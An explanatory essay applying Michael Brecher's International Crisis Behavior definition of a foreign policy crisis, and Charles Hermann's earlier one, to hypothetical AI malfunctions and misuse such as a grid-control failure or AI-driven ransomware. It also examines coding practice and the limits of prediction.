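# Would governments treat an AI incident as a crisis? Michael Brecher's three-part definition applied to AI malfunction and misuse

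## The International Crisis Behavior project and the question of AI incidents

The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project collects data on the military-security crises states have gone through since the end of 1918. Michael Brecher, a political scientist at McGill University, started it in 1975 and directed it with Jonathan Wilkenfeld of the University of Maryland for about four decades. Under the project's definition, a state is in a foreign policy crisis when its highest leaders perceive a threat to basic values, finite time to respond, and a heightened probability that their state will become involved in military hostilities.

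Researchers have applied this definition mostly to invasions, border clashes, blockades and ultimatums. Governments now also have to plan for AI accidents and deliberate misuse of AI. If the ICB definition is a good guide, whether leaders would treat such an event like a border clash depends largely on whether they think it could lead to fighting.

### Origins and size of the project

Brecher began as a specialist on South Asia, with books on Kashmir and on Jawaharlal Nehru, and then wrote on Israel's foreign policy. After more than twenty years on a few conflicts in two regions, he wanted to study crises across the world. Brecher (2018), in *A Century of Crisis and Conflict in the International System*, recalled that scholars then had data on wars but no dataset on crises. The few people he consulted warned him that the job could take decades, and he later conceded that they were right.

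According to the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Project Info* page, scholars in the mid-1970s knew little about how Soviet leaders made decisions in a crisis, about crises outside Europe, or about crises that weak states experienced. They also knew little about what set crises off and how they ended. The project's founders assumed that systematic study could fill these gaps and that the results would help governments manage crises with less damage.

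Wilkenfeld joined in 1975 according to *Michael Brecher* (2022), an American Political Science Association obituary by Wilkenfeld and three other colleagues of Brecher's, but in 1977 according to Brecher himself. Brecher preferred detailed case studies, Wilkenfeld worked with statistics, and the project kept both methods. It has produced 29 in-depth studies, each of how one state's leaders made decisions in one crisis, from Ethiopia facing Italy in 1935 to the United States and North Korea since 1993. It also has a much larger dataset in which researchers describe every crisis with the same set of variables.

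Brecher died in January 2022, aged 96. Kyle Beardsley of Duke University and Patrick James of the University of Southern California now direct the International Crisis Behavior Project, with Wilkenfeld as senior advisor. The current release, Version 16 of 2025, covers the years 1918 to 2021. It includes 512 international crises and 1,131 crisis actors, which are states whose leaders held all three perceptions. *A Study of Crisis*, which Brecher and Wilkenfeld published in 1997, included 412 international crises and 895 foreign policy crises. Version 16 also covers 39 protracted conflicts, which are long hostile relationships between states within which separate crises recur. Because the data stop at 2021, they do not yet include the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 that offer the best evidence on how governments react.

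### What each phrase of the definition means

The definition concerns a state's "highest leadership", a phrase that *Near crises in world politics* (Iakhnis and James, 2019) takes from Brecher and Wilkenfeld. In practice that means presidents, prime ministers and the few people who decide with them. Alarm among generals, regulators or the public does not make a crisis unless these leaders share it. The leaders need only *perceive* the three conditions, so their state is in a foreign policy crisis if they wrongly believe that an attack is coming, but not yet in one if they are unaware of a real attack on the way.

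Decision-makers must perceive "a threat to one or more basic values". Basic values are the things a government most wants to protect, such as the survival of the state and its people, its territory, its political system or its economy.

They must also have "an awareness of finite time for response to the value threat", meaning they believe that the chance to act will run out, although the deadline may be weeks away.

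The remaining perception is "a heightened probability of involvement in military hostilities", meaning that leaders think their state is more likely than before to end up in armed fighting. In many crises, the fighting never happens.

The wording of this last phrase varies. In the archive description of their data, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007) wrote of a "high" probability, where the later wording has "heightened". If a prime minister thinks the chance of fighting has gone from one in a thousand to one in fifty, that chance is heightened, but few people would call it high. "Heightened" covers more cases, so it is the fairer word to use when asking whether an AI incident could ever qualify. In *Introducing ICBe*, Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2024) wrote that the probability of military hostility "has increased", without mentioning anyone's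 perception. Read literally, that would make the condition a fact about the world, whereas in the founders' version it is a belief held by leaders, which is what affects their behaviour.

In the archive description, the three perceptions must also come from a change in the state's external or internal environment, a requirement that shorter versions leave out. So a danger that leaders have lived with for years does not put them in crisis until something changes.

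### One state's crisis and a crisis between states

A foreign policy crisis consists of what one state's leaders perceive, while an international crisis takes place between states. Iakhnis and James quote the project's two-part definition of an international crisis. First, hostile words or acts between two or more states change in kind or grow more intense, with a higher probability of military hostilities. Second, this in turn destabilises the states' relationship and challenges the structure of an international system, whether global or regional. An international crisis begins when the first state's leaders hold all three perceptions that define a foreign policy crisis, and ends when the last state's leaders no longer do.

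The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the standard example. On the morning of 16 October, intelligence officials alerted President Kennedy to Soviet missiles in Cuba, according to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy convened a new National Security Council committee, known as EXCOMM. Teaching American History's *Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that top advisors pressed him to bomb the missile sites and Cuban airfields, but he chose a naval blockade. He announced it on television on 22 October as a "quarantine" because, as Prologue Magazine explains, the word "blockade" would have implied an act of war.

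American leaders held all three perceptions. Kennedy told the public that the missile sites could only be meant for a nuclear strike on the Western Hemisphere. The Soviets were still building the sites, so time to act was running out. Kennedy's advisors were discussing air strikes.

Soviet and Cuban leaders were alarmed by what the United States might do next, rather than by the missiles, which Moscow itself had sent. ICB researchers therefore record three foreign policy crises, one each for the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba, and combine them into one international crisis with three crisis actors. International crises in the full dataset average about 2.2 crisis actors.

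A government can be in a foreign policy crisis over something that its adversary regards as minor. The project's data page describes a study by Hewitt and Wilkenfeld (1999) that found 109 "one-sided" crises between 1918 and 1994, in which one state's leaders believed they were in a crisis and their adversary's leaders did not. That is roughly a quarter of the 412 international crises that Brecher and Wilkenfeld counted for the same years.

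### AI incidents, malfunction and misuse

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or failure causes serious harm or comes close to doing so. If an AI system for air traffic control put two full airliners on the same path and a human controller noticed with a minute to spare, that would be an AI incident even though nobody was hurt.

In a malfunction, an AI system does harm that no person intended. In one hypothetical case, a country's grid operator uses an AI system to balance electricity supply and demand. One January night, the system misreads faulty sensor data and disconnects half the country, and engineers need three days to restore power.

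Misuse means that a person, group or state uses an AI system to do harm. For example, a criminal gang might use AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to break into hospital networks and lock patient records until someone pays a ransom.

Real events will not always fit into one category. If the gang meant to attack one hospital and its agents spread to two hundred, the event began as misuse, but nobody intended most of the harm.

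Either kind of event could, in principle, start a foreign policy crisis. The project calls whatever first produces the three perceptions the trigger. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, the codebook for the data on individual states, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003) define it as a "specific act, event or situational change". They allow for triggers that come from adversary states, non-state actors, changes in the environment and causes inside the state itself. A software fault could therefore be a trigger if it led leaders to form all three perceptions.

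No published study appears to have applied the definition to AI incidents. None of the twenty chapter titles in the project's newest book, *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (University of Michigan Press, 2026), presents AI as a source of crises. One title mentions large language models, as a tool for generating data on events. Any judgement about whether an AI incident meets the three conditions is therefore an inference from the wording of the definition and from other kinds of cases.

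### Why the label matters

Researchers apply the ICB definition after the event, using diaries, memoirs and speeches to work out what leaders perceived and when. Leaders do not consult the definition before they act, but whether an event meets it still matters, because leaders who expect fighting have reasons to handle an event differently from leaders who do not.

One difference is who decides. For each crisis actor, Brecher and Wilkenfeld record how many political leaders helped formulate the main response, excluding bureaucrats, military officers and advisors: one to four, five to ten, or more than ten. They also note whether the leaders used a standing body such as a cabinet or formed a special group, as Belgium did in a 1978 crisis. The operating company and an energy regulator would ordinarily handle a grid failure. If leaders suspected it was the start of an attack, the decisions would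 probably move to a small group around the head of government, much as they did in Washington in 1962.

Crisis responses and technical inquiries also differ in speed. The codebook has a variable for how many days pass between leaders perceiving the trigger and making their main response. Kennedy announced the quarantine six days after he learned of the missiles in Cuba. A technical inquiry into a blackout can take months, which is usually acceptable because its purpose is to find the fault and prevent a repeat.

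The responses that Brecher and Wilkenfeld list range from doing nothing, through protests and embargoes, to mobilisation and large-scale attack. A government that expects fighting puts its forces on alert against a particular opponent, who may notice. A government might well also send soldiers to carry generators and blankets during a winter blackout, but that would not indicate that it expected war.

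Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, give a reason to worry about that moment. They studied 300 crises between 1963 and 2019 for a project supporting US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. They point to some indication that the first moves in a crisis are the most dangerous, because neither side yet understands how the other will read its actions or where its limits lie. Leaders are also under much greater stress than usual. In the blackout, a neighbouring government that saw aircraft leaving their usual bases could not easily tell that a sensor fault was the cause, and might alert its own forces in turn. Conversely, ministers who mistake a real attack for a technical fault lose time they need.

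### Threat and urgency without an enemy

The blackout fits the first two conditions well. Losing heat in half the country in January threatens lives and the economy, and leaders would have hours or days to prevent deaths. But the fault lies in software that the country's own grid operator chose, and no foreign government has done anything. Once leaders know this, they have no reason to expect military hostilities, so they are not in a foreign policy crisis by the ICB definition, regardless of how many people die.

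The attack on the hospitals comes closer because it was deliberate. But governments usually respond to a criminal gang with a police investigation. Leaders would expect military hostilities only if they believed a foreign state was behind the gang, and even then probably not in every case.

This result is awkward because most people would call the blackout a crisis. The political scientist Charles Hermann's earlier definition, which combined threat and short time with surprise, would count it as one. ICB researchers use the term "near crisis" for disputes in which leaders perceive a threat and finite time but no heightened probability of hostilities. Brecher's definition was made for military-security crises between states, so excluding a power failure is not a defect, but it makes the definition difficult to use for predicting what governments will do about AI. If leaders think as Brecher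 described, a government might handle the worst technical accident in its history as a civil emergency, yet put its forces on alert after a malfunctioning drone kills a single soldier on a disputed border.

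## How Brecher arrived at the three conditions, and how a case is coded

Brecher developed his definition by revising Charles Hermann's, which did not mention war. He dropped the requirement of surprise, loosened the time limit and added the expectation of military hostilities, a condition that most AI incidents appear to fail.

### Hermann's definition and its eight situations

By the late 1960s, scholars and statesmen had written a great deal about individual crises, but little of it helped anyone understand the next one. Hermann, in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), attributed this partly to loose use of the word "crisis", which many writers never defined. Some believed every crisis was unique, and most studied one at a time.

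Hermann proposed that a situation is a crisis when it threatens decision-makers' "high-priority goals", restricts the time they have to respond, and surprises them. His definition, like Brecher's later version, depends on how decision-makers perceive the situation.

Hermann expected a government facing all three to decide differently from one facing only two. Its most senior people would take over and skip the usual procedures. With little time to gather information, they would rely on past cases and on their existing view of the source of the trouble as friendly or hostile. They would also be more likely to overreact or underreact. Hermann offered these as hypotheses for others to test.

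Threat, time and awareness each vary by degree, so Hermann drew them as the three dimensions of a cube. Its eight corners represent the extreme combinations, and he illustrated each one with situations American leaders had faced.

| Threat | Time | Awareness | Hermann's name | Example for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Short | Surprise | Crisis | North Korea's attack on South Korea, 1950 |
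| High | Extended | Surprise | Innovative | Britain's notice that it would stop aid to Greece, 1947 |
| Low | Extended | Surprise | Inertia | Khrushchev's fall from power, 1964 |
| Low | Short | Surprise | Circumstantial | The Hungarian uprising, 1956 |
| High | Short | Anticipated | Reflexive | The Berlin blockade, 1948 |
| High | Extended | Anticipated | Deliberative | The Soviet ultimatum on Berlin, 1961 |
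| Low | Extended | Anticipated | Routinized | The recurring question of admitting Communist China to the UN |
| Low | Short | Anticipated | Administrative | The loss of a U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union, 1960 |

Few real situations sit exactly at a corner. In June 1950, President Truman first met his advisers about Korea on a Sunday evening and committed ground troops early that Friday. Hermann placed this decision near, but not at, the short end of the time scale, because a missile attack already under way would leave less time.

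The Berlin blockade is the odd entry in the table, because most historians would call it a crisis. American leaders thought the threat was severe, and supplies in the city were running down. But the Soviets had been restricting traffic to Berlin since January 1948, and in early April General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, had already proposed an airlift. Hermann reasoned that leaders who expect a danger will usually have a plan for it, and that when the danger arrives they carry out the plan almost by reflex, even faster than they would decide in a crisis.

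Under this scheme, the same AI-caused blackout could be a crisis for one government and a reflexive situation for another that had rehearsed for it.

### What Brecher changed

Brecher set out his own version in two articles, "Toward a Theory of International Crisis Behavior" (1977) and "State Behavior in International Crisis" (1979). The second compares the project's definition directly with Hermann's. The effect of each change is easiest to see in cases that Hermann and the ICB researchers classify differently.

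Without the surprise condition, a danger that leaders saw coming can be a crisis. ICB researchers count both the Berlin blockade and China's shelling of Quemoy and Matsu, two island groups that Taiwan held, as crises for the United States. Hermann thought the shelling was probably another reflexive situation, because American intelligence had picked up signs of the assault in early August 1958. *Codebook for ICB2* (Wilkenfeld and Brecher, 2003), the codebook for crisis actors, lists the shelling as the trigger of an American crisis on 23 August. An attack that leaders expect can be as dangerous as a surprise attack. Hermann seems to have come to agree, because *Crises in World Politics* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 1982) mentions that he dropped surprise from his own definition in a 1980 article.

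Replacing "short" time with "finite" time let the definition include slower crises. When Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal on 26 July 1956, Britain and France first tried a conference of canal users and a United Nations resolution, and they did not attack Egypt until the end of October. Hermann therefore classed the situation as innovative rather than as a crisis. Wilkenfeld and Brecher treat the nationalisation as triggering crises for both countries, which fits the revised definition because three months is a finite time, though not a short one. The definition still needs some time limit, or a state's gradual decline over twenty years could count as a crisis.

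Brecher also stated that a crisis can come from inside a state. Hermann had left this open, although all his American examples began abroad. In the ICB data, Austria's crisis of July 1934 began when Austrian Nazis killed Chancellor Dollfuss. Azerbaijan's began in December 1991, when the mostly Armenian population of Nagorno-Karabakh voted for independence.

This change seems to help AI malfunctions qualify, but coders record the trigger separately from the source of the threat, and when the trigger is internal they still look for an outside state as the source. In Lebanon in 1958, for example, domestic opponents of the government triggered the crisis, but Lebanese leaders believed the threat came from Nasser's Egypt. By the same logic, a fault in a country's own grid software could trigger a foreign policy crisis only if leaders saw a foreign state behind the danger or thought one would exploit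 it. An ordinary blackout would therefore give coders no foreign source of threat to record, whether or not anyone expected fighting.

Brecher also replaced "high-priority goals" with "basic values". A government may give high priority to a trade deal or a summit without regarding either as basic to the state. The newer wording is therefore somewhat stricter, though much depends on how coders interpret it.

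The largest change was the hostility condition, the requirement that leaders perceive a heightened probability of military hostilities. Hermann had already quoted a 1967 definition by Oran Young in which a crisis raises the likelihood of violence in the international system, but he left violence out of his own definition. In 1977, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing centred their definition on "a dangerously high probability of war". Brecher and Wilkenfeld agreed that the expectation of fighting was essential, but objected that Snyder and Diesing had ignored time and ruled out crises that occur during a war.

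In the same 1982 article, Brecher and Wilkenfeld said their project dealt with military-security crises. They recognised that political, economic and cultural crises also existed, but were not studying them at that stage. The hostility condition therefore limits the definition to the kind of crisis they had chosen to study.

### "High" or "heightened" probability

The wording of the hostility condition varies, even within a single document. In the 2003 codebook for crisis actors, the entry on triggers refers to a "heightened probability" of involvement in military hostilities, the entry on crises during wars to a "high probability", and the entry on dates only to "the likelihood of military hostilities". Brecher wrote of "the probability of war" in the abstract of his 1979 article, and the International Crisis Behavior Project's website uses "increased likelihood". Both "high" and "heightened"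 appear in the 2003 codebook, so the differences do not reflect a change from an old version to a new one.

The chance of fighting can rise and still be low, and it can also stay high for years without rising. Leaders of two states that have fought several wars, for example, may always think the chance of another is high, even in a quiet year. Brecher's definition does not count such a pair as being in permanent crisis, because it requires the leaders' perceptions to come from some change in their state's environment.

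The rule for ending a crisis supports the reading "heightened". According to Wilkenfeld and Brecher, a crisis ends when leaders' perceptions of threat, time pressure and the likelihood of war decline "toward the pre-crisis norm". Coders therefore compare leaders' expectations with what was normal for that state, and it would be strange to judge the start of a crisis against a fixed level instead.

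No version of the definition gives a number for how high the probability must be. Snyder and Diesing admitted that nobody could specify one, and suggested only that the probability must be high enough to cause an uncomfortable degree of fear and tension.

"War" and "military hostilities" are also different thresholds. The ICB data include the 1973 "Cod War", a fishing dispute between Britain and Iceland, both NATO members. A full-scale war between them was unlikely, but an armed clash at sea was quite possible. Wilkenfeld and Brecher's list of violent acts that can trigger a crisis includes border clashes and the sinking of a ship, so "hostilities" should be read as covering small encounters too.

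These details could decide how coders treat an AI incident. In the cases that come closest to qualifying, leaders will probably suspect a foreign state and begin to discuss force without thinking that fighting is likely. Ministers might well react this way if AI agents damaged their country's water supply and investigators traced the attack to a rival's territory. A coder would include that case if the definition required a heightened probability of hostilities, but not if it required a high probability of war. The "heightened" reading fits the project's practice better.

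### Crises during a war

The condition that leaders expect fighting to start cannot apply to a state already at war. But Brecher and Wilkenfeld found that some changes during wars profoundly affected how leaders coped and what they chose. In these cases, which they called intra-war crises, the threat grew, the time to respond became shorter and the military balance seemed to shift. The definition of an intra-war crisis still requires leaders to perceive a threat to basic values and finite time to respond, but it replaces expected hostilities with a perceived worsening of the military balance.

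When coding crises that occur during a war, Brecher and Wilkenfeld include only turning points, which excludes most battles. The crisis must be an integral part of a war between states, not a civil war or a purely guerrilla one, and at least one of the main adversaries must already be fighting in it. Their examples in *Crises in World Politics* include the fall of France in June 1940, a crisis for Britain, and China's entry into the Korean War in October 1950, a crisis for the United States and South Korea.

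The prospect of losing an ally can be a turning point, even without a defeat, as it was when South Vietnam's leaders learned in October 1972 of agreements between the United States and North Vietnam that could have taken American forces out of the war. The codebooks have a separate category for new weapons, "technological escalation", which includes the German bombing of Britain in 1940. The atomic bomb put Japan's leaders in an intra-war crisis in August 1945.

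AI incidents could meet this variant of the definition more easily. If a country is at war with its neighbour and the AI system that coordinates its air defences fails for two days, its leaders would have good reason to perceive a grave threat, finite time and a worse military balance, even though the enemy did not cause the failure. Brecher and Wilkenfeld also have a category for internal deterioration, such as economic or political collapse, that reduces a state's capacity to wage war. A serious malfunction in a wartime economy might belong there. In peacetime, the same air defence failure would count as a crisis only if leaders thought it made fighting more likely.

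### Coding the Berlin blockade

Coding a case means turning its history into answers to a fixed list of questions. The 2003 data has 80 variables for each crisis actor. The Berlin blockade is a useful example because Hermann and the ICB researchers disagreed about it and the codebooks give several of the answers. Avi Shlaim also wrote one of the project's in-depth studies, about American decisions during the blockade.

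After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each occupied a zone of Germany. They also divided Berlin among themselves, although the city lay deep inside the Soviet zone.

Coders look for the trigger of each state's crisis and the date on which its leaders perceived it. Brecher and Wilkenfeld date the Soviet Union's crisis to 7 June 1948, when Soviet leaders perceived a grave threat in the Western allies' recommendation to integrate their zones. The Soviet Union was the earliest of the four crisis actors, so the international crisis also starts on that date in the ICB data, more than two weeks before the blockade it is named after.

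Coders need to date the crisis separately for each of the other three governments. For the United States, Hermann's account points to 24 June, when the Soviets began to stop traffic to Berlin. The blockade would then be both the Soviet response to an earlier trigger and the trigger for American leaders. If coders treat it as the main Soviet response, the Soviet response time is 18 days, counting the day of the trigger as day one.

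Coders look for the act or event that led leaders to perceive threat, time pressure and the likelihood of hostilities together, and they enter its date as the single date for all three perceptions. If they cannot find the exact day, they enter the month and year.

A single date would be awkward for many AI incidents, because attribution takes time. Ministers might learn of a huge blackout on Monday and see evidence of a foreign attack only on Thursday. A coder would presumably enter Thursday as the date and the evidence as the trigger, because leaders had no reason to expect hostilities before then. The data would then omit the first three days, even if they were the worst for the public.

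The coder also chooses one of nine trigger types, which range from verbal acts, such as threats, to violent acts, such as invasions. None of the nine is a technical accident. An AI malfunction might fit under "external change", which includes changes in weapons and intelligence reports, or under "other non-violent act". Coders separately record which entity caused the trigger. A ransomware gang would be a non-state actor, and a faulty system at a national grid operator would probably be an internal source. No code covers an AI system that acts on its own across borders, so a coder would have to attribute its actions to whoever built or ran it.

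The coder next records the gravity of the threat. The categories are economic, limited military, political and territorial threats, threats to influence, threats of grave damage, threats to existence, and other threats. If leaders felt several of these, the coder enters the gravest one they felt at any time in the crisis.

In the Berlin case, Wilkenfeld and Brecher record that both American and Soviet leaders feared an adverse change in the global balance of power. They use that category only for threats to influence, which rank below threats of grave damage. Leaders can therefore expect hostilities even when they mainly fear losing influence. Conversely, an AI malfunction could endanger thousands of lives without any risk of fighting.

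The natural place to look for the end of the crisis is May 1949, when the Soviet Union lifted the blockade. Coders then record how each side judged the result. The United States, Britain and France saw it as a victory and were satisfied, while the Soviet Union was dissatisfied.

### Evidence and agreement between coders

Most of these answers depend on what leaders believed at the time. Coders use the leaders' own diaries, memoirs and speeches, along with government documents, histories, articles and chronologies of events. For each case they note the mix of sources, from a full set to chronologies alone, so that users of the data can exclude the cases with the weakest sources.

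If a state clearly took part in a crisis but there is no evidence that its leaders held all three perceptions, coders may list it as an involved actor rather than a crisis actor. This keeps coders from guessing what leaders perceived, but it could leave out governments whose leaders were frightened and kept quiet about it.

The accepted sources also have weaknesses. Politicians may exaggerate the danger they faced in their memoirs, because it makes their decisions look braver. Leaders often use speeches during a crisis to frighten an opponent or calm the public. Governments may keep their records secret for decades. Anyone coding the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 now would have to rely mostly on speeches and press reports, and would probably know less about what leaders privately expected than Shlaim knew about Truman's advisers.

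Research assistants did most of the coding, under the direction of Brecher and Wilkenfeld. They worked on the first period, 1929 to 1979, from 1975 to 1987. Brecher and his colleagues consulted specialists on each region, and in their 1982 article they thanked more than thirty for suggestions, including Charles Hermann, who was listed under North America.

The project also revises old cases. With the 2003 release, Brecher and Wilkenfeld warned that new information and corrected errors had substantially changed the coding of some cases, although they did not expect overall trends to change. They advised users to delete earlier versions. For Version 16, the project updated a number of earlier crises after systematically reviewing whether coding practices had been consistent. Anyone can look up a case's main coded values and a narrative summary in the International Crisis Behavior Project's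 *ICB Data Viewer*.

These checks are useful, but they do not show how often two people working separately would code a case the same way, and the 2003 codebook for crisis actors gives no such figure. This hardly matters for the Cuban missile crisis, because any competent coder would find all three perceptions. It matters more when leaders suspected foreign involvement, said little in public and never moved their forces, as might easily happen after an AI incident. Two careful coders could read the same speeches and disagree about whether the prime minister had expected fighting.

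## What the definition can and cannot predict

Coders need to know what a prime minister believed before they can apply the definition. If two coders agree that the prime minister expected fighting, they have therefore classified a case without predicting anything.

Predicting how a government would react to an AI incident requires two claims in addition to Brecher's definition. The first is that events of a certain kind tend to make leaders perceive a threat, finite time to respond and likely hostilities. The second is that leaders with those perceptions tend to decide in typical ways, for example by meeting in smaller groups, seeking more information or weighing fewer options. Even if both claims were false, the definition could still be used to sort cases.

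Brecher set out his model of how states behave in a crisis in a 1979 article, reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008). In a note, he wrote that the model dealt with decisions under stress, "not with crisis warning and forecasting or with crisis management". Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Escalation?*, complained of "unending confusion between measurement, explanation, prediction, and prescription" in the study of crises. They attributed part of this confusion to researchers using hostile acts both as evidence that a crisis exists and as possible causes of its continuing.

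### From an event to leaders' perceptions

A forecast about causes must specify what leaders would have to believe. The definition gives no figure for the probability of hostilities, but in the 1979 article Brecher suggested that "high" could mean 0.50 or more. He added that a marked rise, such as from 0.1 to 0.3, might matter just as much to leaders. He did not discuss smaller rises, which might well be all that an AI incident produces.

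Brecher did propose some links between the perceptions. He expected leaders to think war more likely when they perceived a stronger threat to a more basic value, or when they felt more time pressure. If he was right, a long winter blackout that began with a software fault could make ministers more worried about war just because it was so severe, even without evidence of an attack. But Brecher offered these links as assumptions of the model, and he accepted that leaders can perceive threat and time pressure without treating the situation as an external crisis.

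In a more recent study of escalation, Douglass and colleagues used data on 475 crises to estimate whether each kind of action tends to lengthen or shorten a crisis. Two classic theories hold that threats deter an opponent or that threats provoke one, and they found support for neither in its original form. To simplify the problem, they assumed that a state was already in crisis, so their results don't show which events start crises.

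### What the case studies found about behaviour

The project has much better evidence on how leaders behave once they are in a crisis. Its in-depth studies all use the 1979 model, in which an event changes leaders' perceptions, the perceptions cause stress, and stress affects how leaders cope and what they choose. Coping consists of gathering information, consulting people, choosing the body that will decide, and looking for and comparing options.

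Researchers compare the same government at different levels of stress, so each case has its own baseline. In the pre-crisis period, leaders perceive more threat than usual, but neither a deadline nor a likely war. In the crisis period they perceive all three, and in the post-crisis period at least one of these perceptions weakens.

Brecher first applied the model to Israel's crises of 1967 and 1973, both of which led to war. He and another specialist on Israel independently coded 57 decisions, including whether to mobilise, delay war or accept a ceasefire. Their average agreement was 0.85. The counts below come from the decisions Brecher listed for each level of stress.

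| Level of stress | Decisions | Leaders thought the cost high or very high | No precedent in Israel's earlier crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rising | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Higher | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| Highest | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Declining | 20 | 3 | 13 |

Israeli leaders under little stress mostly made routine decisions that required little sacrifice. When stress was highest, two-thirds of their decisions had no precedent. But the share was almost the same after stress had begun to fall, so stress cannot be the whole explanation. By then Israel was fighting a war or negotiating after one, either of which would have given its leaders new problems to solve.

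Brecher also tested 23 hypotheses that other scholars had drawn from the crises of 1914, Korea in 1950 and Cuba in 1962. Israel's behaviour supported more than two-thirds of them. As stress rose, for example, leaders felt a greater need for information, drew more on past experience, wanted to meet face to face and thought more about the immediate future than the long run.

Six hypotheses from other scholars failed in at least one of the two crises. These scholars had expected decisions to become more centralised, decision groups to shrink, and temporary groups to replace regular bodies. They had also expected leaders to choose before processing enough information, assess the consequences poorly, and make worse choices as time ran short.

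Israeli leaders' behavior did not fit well with the familiar picture of a crisis, in which a handful of people rush to choose between two or three options. As stress rose, the leaders needed more information, as expected, and they consulted people in more improvised ways. But they relied on medium-sized to large institutional bodies for decisions, and they tended to look for more options. In the most stressful week of 1967, they formed a national unity government, which brought more parties into the cabinet.

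These results suggest that ministers who suspected a foreign attack through AI might not retreat into a small group. Such a retreat may be more likely in a presidential system like that of the United States than in a country where the cabinet is used to deciding together.

Two crises in one country are a small sample, but the project's 29 in-depth studies cover different regions, political systems and levels of power. Brecher's graduate students researched 14 of them. In *General Findings*, Brecher (2018) reported that leaders across the 29 crises responded to high stress in widely shared ways, and he presented the evidence as a challenge to conventional wisdom about how leaders cope. He had already said in the McGill Reporter's *Early warnings for international earthquakes* that the Chinese do not act differently from Canadians under this kind of stress, though people take it for granted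 that they do.

The range of countries makes this finding fairly persuasive. Still, all the researchers used Brecher's model and questions, and many had trained with him, which may have made their conclusions more alike. A study by an independent team using a different model would be a stronger test.

The case studies also fit an AI malfunction poorly. In a winter blackout with no suspected attacker, ministers would perceive a threat and a deadline but would not think war likely. This matches neither the pre-crisis period, which has no deadline, nor the crisis period, when leaders expect hostilities. The studies therefore cannot be used to predict whether ministers would stick to routine, as Israeli leaders mostly did at low stress, or start improvising. They would be a better guide if ministers came to believe that a foreign government had caused the blackout and might attack again.

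### The events that never became crises

The main ICB dataset includes a case only if the leaders of at least one state held all three perceptions. Douglass and colleagues report in *Introducing ICBe* that the ICB researchers surveyed world news archives, asked regional experts, and checked the list against non-English sources and other databases of war and conflict. This produced a good list of crises, but a forecaster also needs a list of threatening events that did not become crises.

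The ICB data include only events that led to a crisis, so researchers can use them to calculate what share of crises began with a certain kind of event, but not how often that kind of event leads to a crisis. Suppose ten crises in the data had begun with a technical failure. If governments had faced 20 such failures since 1918, half would have led to a crisis. If they had faced 2,000, only one in 200 would have. The ICB data would be the same in both cases.

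Other lists of crises have a similar problem. Newswise describes a list of 120 occasions between 1989 and 2019 when a threatening development overseas led to intense, high-level deliberation in Washington. Each time, the president had to decide whether the situation justified sending military forces. A large accident that didn't raise that question would not be on the list, even if it led to equally intense deliberation.

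Brecher and Wilkenfeld wanted to compare crises with one another, so it made sense to collect only crises. Their data also contain some useful contrasts, such as one-sided crises, where researchers can ask why two governments reacted differently to the same events. The separate data on near crises partly make up for the lack of non-crises.

But even these cases are disputes between states. To estimate how often an AI incident would lead to a crisis, a forecaster would also have to count the blackouts, hospital shutdowns and software failures that no government connected with another state. I expect these to be by far the largest group. If so, a forecast based only on past crises would greatly overestimate the risk.

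### Reading leaders' minds afterwards

Coders work from records and know how each case ended, which may affect how they read ambiguous evidence. Once a war has broken out, a vague remark in an earlier speech can look like a sign that the speaker expected it. Coders might also reason circularly. Without a diary or cabinet minutes, a coder might infer from a mobilisation that leaders expected fighting. If enough coders did this, the data would show that leaders who expect fighting tend to mobilise, but only because the coders had assumed it.

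People can disagree about what happened even when they read the same account. For *Introducing ICBe*, Douglass and colleagues had several people read the same ICB crisis narratives and label the actors, actions and other details in each sentence. For a typical label, 31 per cent of the other novice coders had chosen the same one, and 65 per cent of the other experts. Agreement rose to 73 per cent after the researchers removed labels with too little support. Some of the disagreement was harmless, because there were many labels and some coders used more of them than others. The figures also concern events in general, not the three perceptions in Brecher's definition. But the coders at least shared an account, and as the researchers pointed out, history offers "no genuine ground truth about what occurred, only surviving texts about it".

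Those texts can be sparse. For the 1973 pre-crisis period, Brecher analysed nine public speeches and interviews by three Israeli leaders, Golda Meir, Yigal Allon and Moshe Dayan. Some dated from early 1972, and only one came from the two weeks before the war. The texts are good evidence of how the leaders saw the world, but weaker evidence of what they expected just before the war. Brecher supplemented such texts with memoirs, historical accounts and, where he could, interviews.

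The same case also provides the best reply to the objection. Shortly before the war, Israeli leaders put off further discussion of the danger until 7 October. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Brecher knew about the attack but still placed the decision in the lowest stress phase, because the leaders had not thought war was close. With good enough records, researchers can separate what leaders believed from what happened later.

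The definition is defensible as a way of classifying past cases, but it does not help much with forecasting, because forecasters will not have the cabinet minutes on the morning after an AI incident. They have to rely on what is visible at the time, such as who owns the system, what investigators have said and how well the two governments were getting on beforehand.

### A machine acting on no one's orders

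Most triggers in the ICB data are things people did on purpose. Even the internal triggers Brecher listed in 1979 were strikes, demonstrations, riots, assassinations, sabotage and attempted coups. Few past triggers resemble damage that a private company's AI system does without anyone ordering it.

The difference matters because, in Brecher's model, leaders choose their response partly by considering what other states will do. After an attack, they can ask what the attacker wants and whether a threat or a concession would stop it. After a malfunction, there may be no one who intended the harm. If a system from a foreign company shut down a country's ports, the company's government might know no more about the cause than the victims. Threatening that government would achieve little if it could not switch the system off.

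One answer is that leaders react to what they believe about an event, and those beliefs may be ordinary even if the technology is new. Ministers who think a rival government ordered the port shutdown face a familiar problem, whether or not they are right. Lebanon's leaders in 1958 likewise believed a foreign government was behind their domestic opponents. On this view, past crises are a reasonable guide to how leaders would react to deliberate misuse and to malfunctions they mistake for attacks.

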